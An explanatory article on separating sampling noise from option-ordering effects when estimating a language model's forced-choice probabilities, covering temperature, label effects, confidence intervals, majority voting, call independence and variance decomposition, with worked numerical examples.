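# Separating sampling noise from ordering effects when estimating a language model's choice probabilities

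## What is being estimated, and what can make the estimate wrong?

Researchers usually estimate a language model's choice probabilities by asking it the same question, with two or more options, many times and counting the answers. Two things can distort the count. The first is sampling noise. The model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so a small sample can mislead by chance, though collecting more answers reduces this error. The second is an ordering effect, in which the model answers differently when the same options appear in another order. Collecting more answers in the same order doesn't reduce this effect, so a study can report a very precise estimate that is far from what its readers think it measures.

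### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words, characters or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A sampling step picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that the variation comes from the sampling step. The same prompt yields the same probabilities, but two calls can sample different tokens and so produce different text.

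A setting called temperature controls how closely the sampling follows the model's own probabilities. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, then

P(token *i*) = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower temperatures increase the leading token's probability, and higher ones flatten the differences. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at *T* = 1, the leading token's probability rises to 0.99 at *T* = 0.5 and drops to 0.75 at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, that probability approaches 1, and "temperature 0" in practice means taking the leading token without sampling.

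Setting the temperature to 0 mostly hides the uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that a model can return one fixed answer even when its probabilities are widely spread. The answer can also still vary between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this leftover variation to server traffic. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using it, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of rounded numbers. The sums then differ slightly, which is presumably enough to change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

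Researchers cannot choose the temperature for some current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. Developers also cannot turn off reasoning on these models, which determine when and how much to reason before answering. This reasoning is sampled too, so two calls can reason differently and reach different answers. The model still has a long-run rate of choosing each option, but because it may reason first, researchers cannot read that rate off the first token of the reply. They have to call the model repeatedly and count how often it chooses each option.

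When a company exposes token probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first, the choice probabilities can be read directly instead of estimated by sampling. Wasson and colleagues did this with five such models, asking each for a one-token answer, "1" or "2". In every model, the two labels together held at least 98% of the probability on average, so ignoring the other tokens lost little. This method has no sampling noise, but it does not reduce ordering effects.

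### A forced choice and the running example

In a forced choice, the prompt requires the model to name one of the options. With two options, x and y, each answer counts as 1 if the model picks x and 0 if it picks y. The average of these values estimates the choice probability, which is the probability that the model picks x under a given condition. A condition is one exact prompt, including its wording, option labels and option order, together with fixed model settings.

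Each call must start a fresh conversation for the answers to count as separate draws, so that no answer can influence the next. This is easier with models than with people. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observes that people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, which makes it nearly impossible to get independent repeat answers from them. Some of a model's replies will be refusals or gibberish. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) discards any reply that names neither option, which is reasonable, but the result then describes only the occasions on which the model gave a usable answer.

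Suppose a model chooses x with probability p1 = 0.9 when x comes first and p2 = 0.4 when x comes second. Only the order changes, while the wording and x's label stay the same. The ordering effect is p1 − p2 = 0.5. The order-balanced probability, which gives each order equal weight, is (p1 + p2)/2 = 0.65.

A researcher who lists x first and makes 1,000 calls will see the model choose x about 900 times. The estimate will nearly always be within two percentage points of 0.9, which is about 0.25 above 0.65, the average over the two orders. Making 10,000 calls would only bring the estimate closer to 0.9. A colleague who listed x second would get an estimate close to 0.4. Both estimates would have narrow error bars, but the two researchers would disagree about which option the model favours.

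The same numbers mean that the model picks y with probability 0.6 when y comes first and 0.1 when y comes second. Whichever option comes first is therefore picked more often than not, as expected under position bias, the tendency to pick whatever is in a particular place in the list.

Lowering the temperature makes this worse. If the answer is a single token and the figures of 0.9 and 0.4 hold at temperature 1, the formula above gives the following:

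| Temperature | p1 | p2 | Ordering effect | Order-balanced probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At a temperature near zero, sampling noise disappears, so every repeat of a prompt gives the same answer, but that answer depends entirely on the order of the options. A researcher who checked reliability by repeating one prompt would find perfect agreement and miss the order effect. The order-balanced probability also changes, from 0.65 to 0.50, so a choice probability means little without the settings used to estimate it.

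### Three quantities a researcher may want

Whether 0.9 is a bad estimate depends on what it was supposed to estimate.

One possible target is the choice probability under one exact prompt. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer complaints, and its software always sends the same prompt, with "refund" listed before "escalate". To predict what the software will do, the company needs p1, which is 0.9. What the model would do with the options reversed is irrelevant, so order causes no error in this estimate.

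Another target is the order-balanced probability, 0.65, which gives both orders equal weight. This suits a researcher who regards the order as arbitrary and doesn't want the result to depend on it. But equal weights are the researcher's choice and may not match how often each order occurs in use. If a shopping assistant is shown x first 80% of the time, it chooses x at a rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and 0.65 would be a poor prediction.

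Broader claims, such as "this model tends to favour x over y", require an average over a population of reasonable wordings and orders. The running example cannot provide that average because it covers only one wording. Researchers also have to define what counts as reasonable. Messing requires the variants of a prompt to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Within those limits, he treats wordings as random draws from a larger set. He treats the model and the temperature as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately and do not want to generalise beyond them. Adding more questions does not reduce the error that comes from using a single wording.

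*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, draws a parallel distinction for test scores. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Similarly, the 1,000 calls in the running example support a firm statement about one prompt and a much weaker one about prompts in general.

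So the gap of 0.25 is an error only when estimating the order-balanced probability. Using one order may also cause an error in estimating the average over wordings and orders, but p1 and p2 alone are not enough to calculate the size of that error.

### When the orders form a complete list

Two options can be presented in only two orders, so a researcher who runs both has covered every possible order. The only uncertainty left in the order-balanced probability is sampling noise within each order.

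Running every order quickly becomes impractical as the number of options grows. Three options have 6 orders, four have 24, and ten have 3,628,800. With a long list, researchers run a small selection of orders, so their average depends partly on which ones they selected.

Researchers who can't test every order can at least choose carefully which ones to test. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) presented ten therapeutic frameworks to each model in only ten orders, and ran each order three times for each of fifteen cases. The orders came from a Williams Latin square, a design in which every option occupies every position once and directly follows every other option once. This balances only position and immediate neighbours, and because all sixteen models saw the same ten orders, any other peculiarity of those orders would affect every model's results. The design allows a fair comparison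 between models, but the ten orders were chosen deliberately, not sampled at random from the 3.6 million possible, so the usual formulas for random samples don't strictly apply.

A simpler scheme rotates the list, moving the first option to the end until every option has appeared in every position. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes AnyJev, which averages over these rotations and also corrects for favoured labels. On two tasks with 20 options, it cut the share of answers that changed with the order from 0.33 to between 0.14 and 0.18. This took 20 times the computation and still left a good deal of order dependence.

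There is some reason to think that most of the possible orders hardly matter. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B judge each option without seeing it in a list. With 20 options, the top three held 99.9% of the probability for 83% of the questions in one task and 93% in another. Order mostly affected which of those leading options the model chose. If that holds elsewhere, a modest number of orders may be enough, provided they shuffle the leading options thoroughly.

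Even with only two options, a study that uses both orders and five phrasings covers every order but only a sample of the possible phrasings, because no list of phrasings is complete. Its reported uncertainty should account for the phrasings it did not test.

### Order, labels, wording and evidence

Researchers use "order effect" loosely, and a test that changes an option's position can easily change something else too, usually its label. If A always marks the first option and B the second, swapping the options changes both the position and the letter of x. The results will then be identical whether a model favors the letter A or the first position. This distinction matters in practice, because the literature review in *GYROval* (2026) includes a finding of bias toward "A" across 43 models that persisted when the option order was random.

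Separating order effects from label effects takes four conditions, with x placed first and second under each of the two labels. Keeping x's label fixed, as in the running example, isolates the effect of order but not the effect of the label. If the model is biased toward x's label, that bias raises both p1 and p2, and therefore their average of 0.65, and balancing the order will not remove it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* deals with this by drawing two random letters as labels for each pair of options, then running every prompt variant in both orders several times.

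Rewording the question can also change the ordering effect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small order effects, except in GPT-5-mini. For that model, the effect was 15.8 percentage points toward the first-listed option when the prompt asked it to restate its answer openly, but 23.3 points toward the last-listed option under a yes/no question and 12.9 points toward the last-listed option under a forced choice. An ordering effect measured with one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the effect with another, and pooling results across wordings would partly cancel opposite effects.

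Finally, a researcher can leave the options alone and reorder other material in the prompt, such as two witness statements or two earlier questions. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) asked two questions in both orders, keeping the model's first answer in the conversation when asking the second, and separately swapped the option labels. Such reordering changes what the model has read and answered before it reaches the later question. It is also less obvious that the order should make no difference, since events have a sequence and a later report may correct an earlier one. The gap between p1 and p2 does not indicate the size of these effects.

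### Why this matters for claims about values

Statements about what a model values often rest on forced choices like these. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, covering seven moral principles at six levels of severity. They showed every pair in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or changed whether a consistent ranking existed at all. In one combination, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from the bottom in the other. The researchers read the probabilities directly, so taking more samples would not have removed these differences.

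## How many samples does one ordering need?

Wasson and colleagues could read choice probabilities directly, but most researchers have to estimate them by counting answers, which introduces sampling noise. If the calls are independent, the noise depends only on the choice probability and the number of calls. The formulas below cover one condition at a time, so a study that runs two orders has to apply them to each order separately.

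### The standard error

With answers scored 1 for x and 0 for y, the average score is *p*, the choice probability. A score of 1 is 1 − *p* away from that average and a score of 0 is *p* away from it. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The variances of independent answers add up, so the total of *n* answers has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* turns it into a share and divides the variance by *n*². The square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true probability:

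SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Unless *n* is small or *p* is close to 0 or 1, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. This distance is the 95% margin in the table.

| Calls | SE at *p* = 0.5 | 95% margin | SE at *p* = 0.9 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | ±0.310 | 0.095 | ±0.186 |
| 30 | 0.091 | ±0.179 | 0.055 | ±0.107 |
| 100 | 0.050 | ±0.098 | 0.030 | ±0.059 |
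| 385 | 0.025 | ±0.050 | 0.015 | ±0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | ±0.031 | 0.009 | ±0.019 |

To plan a study, turn the formula around. A margin of *m* takes

*n* = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

calls. At *p* = 0.5, a margin of five percentage points takes 385 calls and a margin of one point takes about 9,600, because five times the precision costs 25 times the calls. A probability of 0.9 is cheaper to estimate, at 139 and about 3,460 calls. Researchers don't know *p* in advance, so they usually plan for 0.5, where the noise is greatest.

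### Small samples and extreme probabilities

After the study, *p* is still unknown, so the simplest 95% interval uses the observed share, *p̂*, in its place: *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). This works badly when *p̂* is near 0 or 1. If the model picks x in ten calls out of ten, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though ten calls can't establish that *p* is exactly 1. If it picks x in nine out of ten, the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.09, but a probability can't exceed 1.

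These cases are common in the running example. When x comes first and *p* is 0.9, there is a 35% chance that all ten calls produce x. Across all possible outcomes, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value in only about 65% of ten-call studies.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the simple interval on 80,000 simulated datasets with known true probabilities. Even with 100 answers, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, averaged over all values of *p*. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also performed poorly. If ten observed answers are identical, every resample is identical too, so the bootstrap estimates zero error.

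Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the simple interval for scoring models on large sets of questions. Bowyer and colleagues also accept it for samples in the thousands, so they disagree with Miller less than it seems. But 10 or 30 calls per prompt are far too few for the interval to work.

The Wilson interval is a better choice for small samples. Instead of using one standard error based on *p̂*, it checks every candidate value of *p* against the standard error that this value would imply. It keeps the candidates for which

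(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

Solving this quadratic for *p*, with *z* = 1.96, gives

centre = (*p̂* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If the model chooses x in nine of ten calls, the Wilson interval has centre (0.9 + 0.192)/1.384 = 0.789 and half-width 1.96 × √(0.009 + 0.0096)/1.384 = 0.193, so it runs from 0.60 to 0.98. With ten out of ten, it runs from 0.72 to 1. When *p* is 0.9, the ten-call Wilson interval contains the true value 93% of the time, compared with 65% for the simple interval. With 900 out of 1,000, the two intervals differ by less than 0.002 at either end.

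Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all values of *p* are equally likely. For nine out of ten it runs from 0.59 to 0.98, so it matters little which of the two intervals a researcher uses.

Passing a ten-repeat consistency test doesn't show that a model almost always gives the same answer. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers matched. They call this 0.99-consistency because a model must give the same answer with a probability of about 0.99 to pass almost every time. But a model that gives its most likely answer with probability 0.9 still passes 74% of the time, and one with probability 0.8 passes 38% of the time.

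Their comparison between models is more useful because it shows that there is no standard amount of sampling noise to plan for. On general-knowledge questions at temperature 1.0, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were consistent on 11%, 34% and 50% of the questions, while three larger models were consistent on 87% to 98%. A short pilot run with the model in question is therefore worth doing.

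If the model never picks an option in *n* calls, the upper bound on that option's probability is about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This comes from setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance that an option with probability *p* never appears in *n* calls, to 0.05. After 100 calls without a single y, the probability of y could still be as high as 3%. To show that a model picks an option less than once in a thousand calls, a researcher would need about 3,000 calls in which it never did. The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. At *n* = 10 it gives 0.30, while the exact bound is 0.26.

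### Finding the majority answer

Many studies don't need the probability itself, only the option that the model picks more often. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, analyses majority votes over repeated calls. If the model picks an option with probability *q*, the chance that this option wins a vote over an odd number *K* of independent calls is

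Σ<sub>k > K/2</sub> C(*K*, *k*) *q*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *q*)<sup>K−k</sup>,

where C(*K*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* calls out of *K*. The next table compares the calls needed for a good estimate with the calls needed for a reliable vote.

| Probability of the more frequent option | Calls for a margin of ±0.05 | Calls for a 95% chance of the right majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 139 | 3 |
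| 0.6 | 369 | 67 |
| 0.55 | 381 | about 270 |
| 0.52 | 384 | about 1,700 |

When the model has a clear favourite, finding it takes very few samples. When the options are nearly tied, finding the favourite takes more samples than estimating its probability to within five points. In that case it is usually better to report the estimate, because "close to even" is more informative than the name of a narrow winner.

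A majority vote can be reliable and still apply to only one order. In the running example, the majority answer is x in 97% of three-call votes with x first, but y in 95% of 67-call votes with x second. Wang also points out that voting changes the quantity under study, because taking the majority shifts the model's expected score, whereas averaging the answers does not. With x first, a vote of three raises it from 0.9 to 0.97.

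### The Coin Flip Judge study

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how many votes are needed on a real task, judging which of two responses to a question is better. Two small, older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of responses to 29 questions in ten categories, including coding, writing and ethics. Each pair had one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and Yagubyan chose pairs in which the two responses were similar in quality.

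Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1.0, and ties were possible. A task's flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Tasks with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |

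The mean of about 14% describes few of the tasks. On roughly half of them the judges hardly wavered, and on some of the rest they came close to guessing. (A flip rate above 50% is possible because of the ties. On that task the most common verdict got only 44% of the votes.)

Yagubyan then drew random sets of verdicts from the 50 and checked how often each set's majority matched the reference verdict, the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about 3 verdicts, and 95% took 11.

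In the paper's abstract, the number rises to 15 for high-variance questions, but that figure is for a lower standard of 90%. For the 15 tasks with flip rates of at least 10%, even 50 verdicts were not enough to reach 95%. So "11 to 15 repeats" is a fair summary for typical tasks but much too low for hard ones. If every hard task had exactly the group's mean flip rate of 23.6%, nine votes would reach 95%. The actual requirement is much higher because a few nearly tied tasks lower the average.

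The reference verdict is also an estimate. If a judge chooses one response with probability 0.55, a majority vote over 50 samples will select that response only about three times in four.

A bigger problem is that Yagubyan randomized the order of the two responses from trial to trial, so the flip rates mix sampling noise with ordering effects. In the running example, x would win 65% of the verdicts under random ordering, for a flip rate of 35%. With the order fixed, the flip rate would be 10% in one order and 40% in the other, or 25% on average. The 11 repeats were needed to recover a verdict under random ordering, and a fixed order may need fewer.

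The study measures position bias, but the result is hard to interpret because the paper uses "A" both for the response shown first and for the one that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Response "A" won the most votes on 21 of the 29 tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and on 17 with GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may simply have favoured its own responses.

Extra votes cannot remove variation that comes from the wording of the judging prompt or the choice of judge. On a subset of ten tasks, rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons. The two judges agreed on the majority verdict for only 22 of the 29 tasks.

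### Reading the probability instead of counting

Reading token probabilities avoids sampling noise, and Miller recommends it whenever the model can answer in a single token without reasoning first.

Reading the probabilities directly can save a very large number of calls. Wasson and colleagues needed choice probabilities for 126 pairs of moral violations in two orders, or 252 readings per model. Estimating each one to within five percentage points by counting sampled answers could have taken up to 385 calls, or about 97,000 per model. The commercial providers returned only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers took the probabilities of "1" and "2" from that list and rescaled them to add up to 1. They set the temperature to 1.0 for these models so that the returned values would match the models' own probabilities.

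The method couldn't be used with Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't provide token probabilities. Wasson and colleagues also note that models may reach different conclusions when they can elaborate before answering, so their measurements describe only the immediate response.

For a reasoning model, call the text it writes before answering the trace, *R*, and let *q*(*R*) be the probability that it answers x after writing that text. The choice probability is then the average of *q*(*R*) over all the traces the model might write:

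*p* = E[*q*(*R*)].

Nobody can list all those traces, so some sampling is unavoidable. But if the token probabilities are available at the point where the model gives its answer, a researcher can sample *n* traces, read *q*(*R*) after each one and average the readings. The average has the right expected value, and it is less noisy than a count. The variance of a count splits into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* = Var[*q*(*R*)]/*n* + E[*q*(*R*)(1 − *q*(*R*))]/*n*.

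The first term on the right side comes from differences between traces, and the second comes from randomly drawing the final answer. Averaging the readings leaves only Var[*q*(*R*)]/*n*, because no final answer is drawn.

Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization. *The Weakest Link* (2026) applies it to training and proves that replacing a sampled token with its exact average, given the preceding text, lowers the variance of the training signal. That average usually covers a vocabulary of 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, but a forced choice has only two labels. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explicit use of the technique in language-model training is just beginning.

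Averaging the probability of x after each trace, instead of counting choices, helps less when the trace largely settles the choice. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the researcher samples 100 traces, so counting gives a standard error of 0.030. If half the traces lead to x with probability 0.98 and half with probability 0.82, averaging cuts the standard error to 0.008. If instead 90% of the traces lead to x with probability 0.99 and the rest with probability 0.09, the standard error falls only to 0.027.

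The second pattern is probably closer to how reasoning models behave, since a model that has just written that x is better will almost certainly answer x. The gain may therefore be small, and it is unavailable for many commercial models. Wasson and colleagues, for example, switched reasoning off because they could not extract token probabilities after it.

### Why temperature zero is no remedy

Setting the temperature to 0 hides sampling noise without measuring it. The model could pick x a hundred times in a row at temperature 0 whether its probability of picking x at temperature 1 is 0.51 or 0.99.

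Miller warns against setting the temperature to 0 in a section headed "Don't touch the thermostat!", using the example of true/false questions that the model answers in one token. Suppose the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each probability rounds to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Repeating the calls can reduce sampling noise at the original temperature, but it cannot reduce variance between questions. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, temperature 0 also changes the average score, from 2/3 to 3/4. Temperature 0 makes sense only if the goal is to learn how the model behaves at that temperature.

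Outputs can still vary substantially at temperature 0. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Those were free-text answers, where one changed word counts as a difference, so forced choices should vary less.

In the Coin Flip Judge study, setting the temperature to 0 cut the mean flip rate over ten trials per task to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. With GPT-4.1-mini, seven tasks still had flips, and one had a flip rate of 50%. Yagubyan suspects rounding and batching on the server. If these trials also randomized the order, as the main experiment did, the 50% rate could instead come from a judge that always picks the response in the same position and has no randomness of its own.

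### Are the calls independent?

All the sample sizes above assume that every call draws independently from the same probabilities. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, makes this assumption because the provider handles each request in isolation.

But isolated calls can still be affected by something they share, such as a server or software version. Liu warns that the voting formula may fail if a server reuses hidden state between calls. Stored answers are also a problem, because one that is returned 100 times is still only one sample. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided closed commercial models partly because those models may reuse stored answers.

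Even a weak dependence matters in a large study. If any two answers have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate becomes

*p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*.

With ρ = 0.01 and 1,000 calls, the variance is 11 times what it would be if the calls were independent, so the estimate is only as precise as one from about 91 independent calls. More calls from the same source barely help, because the variance never falls below ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

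Some evidence suggests that the variation between identical requests arises afresh with each call, which is harmless for the formulas. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes an automated judge that ranked sets of items. The researchers sent 100 identical requests again after at least a day and got exactly the same ranking 78 times and the same top item 95 times. They first attributed the differences to overnight changes on the provider's side, but when they repeated the test, median agreement was nearly the same within single days (80.5%) as across two days (80.0%).

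*Ask Again* (2026) repeated questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and compared the lists of answers. If a service had drifted during a run, answers collected close together should have been more alike than those collected further apart. The correlation between time gap and similarity was almost zero for all three, between −0.002 and 0.009. Since a typical run lasted three to seven minutes, the test could have missed changes over longer periods.

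Slower changes do seem to occur. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports daily and weekly cycles in performance. If so, an average over many calls depends on when the researcher made them, and more calls do not necessarily bring it closer to a single true value.

The most worrying report is an anecdote from an online discussion of *Utility Engineering*, a paper that infers models' values from forced choices. A commenter repeatedly asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving a life and receiving $30. Sometimes the token probabilities favoured the money by about 60% to 40%, and at other times they favoured the life by about 90% to 10%. The model would get "stuck" in one of these states and return the same split for every request over a short period.

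The paper's first author replied that his team had not had this problem and that their results were nearly identical across runs. He suggested that the commenter might have caused it by requesting several answers in one call. The commenter answered that almost all the requests had asked for a single answer, and that anyone who looks only at sampled answers, not at the probabilities behind them, will miss the problem.

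Both accounts could be true. A large study that runs for hours would pass through both states many times, so its averages could be stable even if neighbouring calls were strongly dependent. This is still one person's experience with one prompt and an old model, and the exchange doesn't establish how common the problem is. But that experience conflicts with the statement by Wasson and colleagues that an identical prompt returns identical values on every trial. Their statement should hold for Llama 4, which they ran on their own hardware, but is less certain for the four models they reached through providers.

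In the commenter's two states, the model chose the life with probability 0.9 or 0.4, the same values as p1 and p2 in the running example. If the model does switch between such states, a researcher who made all the calls in one order and then all the calls in the other could get a different state for each order and report an ordering effect of 0.5 where none exists.

The error bars would not show this problem. If each state is equally likely, 100 calls in a single sitting would produce a reported standard error of 0.03 or 0.05, while the true one is 0.25. Spreading the same 100 calls over 20 sittings, with five calls in each, would reduce the true standard error to 0.07.

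The remedy is to spread the calls out and interleave the two orders. With 1,000 calls per order, a researcher could run 20 batches at different hours and on different days, each with 50 calls in each order, shuffled together. A change on the server would then affect both orders about equally. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used a simpler version, spacing 30 repeats of each prompt 60 seconds apart. That covers about half an hour, which is long enough to detect a change that lasts a few minutes but not a daily cycle.

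Batches also make it possible to test for dependence. For one order, let *p̂*<sub>b</sub> be the share of x in batch *b* and *p̂* the overall share, and compute

Σ<sub>b</sub> (*p̂*<sub>b</sub> − *p̂*)² / (*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/50).

If the calls are independent, this sum should be around 19 for 20 batches, and it will exceed 30 only about 5% of the time. A sum above 30 means the batches differ by more than sampling noise can explain. The researcher should then treat each batch as a single observation and estimate the standard error as the standard deviation of the 20 batch shares divided by √20.

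Recording the time of each call and the model name the provider returns also helps, since the name can change during a study. In *Ask Again*, four of 20,000 ChatGPT records were labeled as coming from a reasoning version instead of the usual model, and answers with different labels were slightly less alike. Where token probabilities are available, the most direct check is to send one prompt repeatedly over several days and see whether the probabilities change.

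## How can an ordering effect be told from sampling noise?

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question ten times with x listed first and ten times with x listed second. The model picks x nine times in the first order and four times in the second. The gap could come from the order, from chance, or from both. Repeating each prompt makes it possible to separate the two, because answers to an identical prompt differ only through sampling noise. The methods below all compare variation within an order to variation between orders. They apply to a single question and assume that the calls are independent and the two orders are interleaved.

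### Splitting the variance

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) begin with two imaginary models that judge which of two candidates is better. Both pick candidate A half the time overall, but one has a 50% chance of picking A on every prompt, while the other always picks A on half of the prompts and never on the rest. Only repeating a prompt, or changing it, can distinguish the two models.

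The law of total variance expresses this difference in numbers. Let *A* be an answer, scored 1 for x and 0 for y, and let *O* be the order, which the researcher picks at random with equal chances. Then

Var(*A*) = E[Var(*A* | *O*)] + Var(E[*A* | *O*]).

The term E[Var(*A* | *O*)] is the within-condition variance, the average variance of single answers in the same order. Var(E[*A* | *O*]) is the between-condition variance, which measures how far the choice probabilities themselves differ between orders. In the running example, where p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.4:

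within = (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6)/2 = 0.165

between = [(0.9 − 0.65)² + (0.4 − 0.65)²]/2 = 0.0625

total = 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275

The two parts of the variance add up exactly to the total. With two orders, the between-condition variance is (p1 − p2)²/4. Wang applies the same law to benchmark scores, with questions in place of orders.

The share of the total that comes from differences between orders is the intraclass correlation:

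ICC = between/(within + between) = 0.0625/0.2275 = 0.27.

The correlation between two answers in the same randomly chosen order is 0 if order makes no difference and 1 if order determines the answer. It can serve as ρ in the earlier formula for dependent calls. With ρ = 0.27, 100 calls in one order provide about as much information on the order-balanced probability as 3.5 calls that each use a freshly drawn order. Even an unlimited number of calls in one order would provide only as much information as 1/ρ, or about 3.6, of those calls.

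Temperature changes the split much more than it changes the total. Using the same formula for temperature as before, the running example gives:

| Temperature | Within | Between | Total | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.228 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.063 | 0.228 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.023 | 0.240 | 0.09 |

Lowering the temperature here mostly replaces sampling noise with order dependence. Feng and colleagues saw this in Qwen3.6-27B, where variation between repeated calls almost vanished at temperature 0 while variation between orders roughly tripled. But if x is the more likely choice in both orders, the model chooses x every time at a low enough temperature, and both kinds of variation disappear.

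### When order becomes the larger source of error

Suppose the researcher picks one of the two orders by tossing a coin, makes all *n* calls in that order, and uses the share of x to estimate the order-balanced probability. The average squared error is

between + within/*n*.

More calls reduce only the part that comes from sampling:

| Calls in one order | Squared error from sampling | Squared error from order | Typical total error |
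|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1650 | 0.0625 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.0550 | 0.0625 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.0165 | 0.0625 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.0017 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

Order contributes more error than sampling once

*n* > within/between = 2[p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/(p1 − p2)².

In the running example the ratio is 0.165/0.0625 = 2.64, so from the third call onward order causes more error than sampling noise. The coin toss is used only to define an average. A researcher who always lists x first has the same error from order, because both orders are 0.25 away from 0.65.

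A small ordering effect takes many more calls to outweigh sampling noise. If the choice probabilities under the two orders are 0.55 and 0.45, it takes 99 calls, and if they are 0.51 and 0.49, it takes about 2,500. For a given gap, it takes fewer calls when the probabilities are near 0 or 1, because there is less sampling noise. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.89, which are also ten points apart, it takes 22 calls.

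All of this requires knowing p1 and p2. A researcher with only a handful of answers has to estimate the difference between p1 and p2, and many studies start by counting how often the answer changes.

### What a changed answer proves

A common check on a model is to reverse the options and see whether it still picks the same one. If its choice changes, the cause could be the new order or sampling noise, because the second call is also a new draw.

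Two answers to the identical prompt differ if one is x and the other y, which can happen in two ways. The repeat disagreement is therefore 2p1(1 − p1) = 0.18 with x first and 2p2(1 − p2) = 0.48 with x second. The average is

p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) = 0.33.

When the researcher reverses the order between the two calls, the answers differ if the model picks x only when it comes first or only when it comes second. The swap disagreement is

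p1(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)p2 = 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58.

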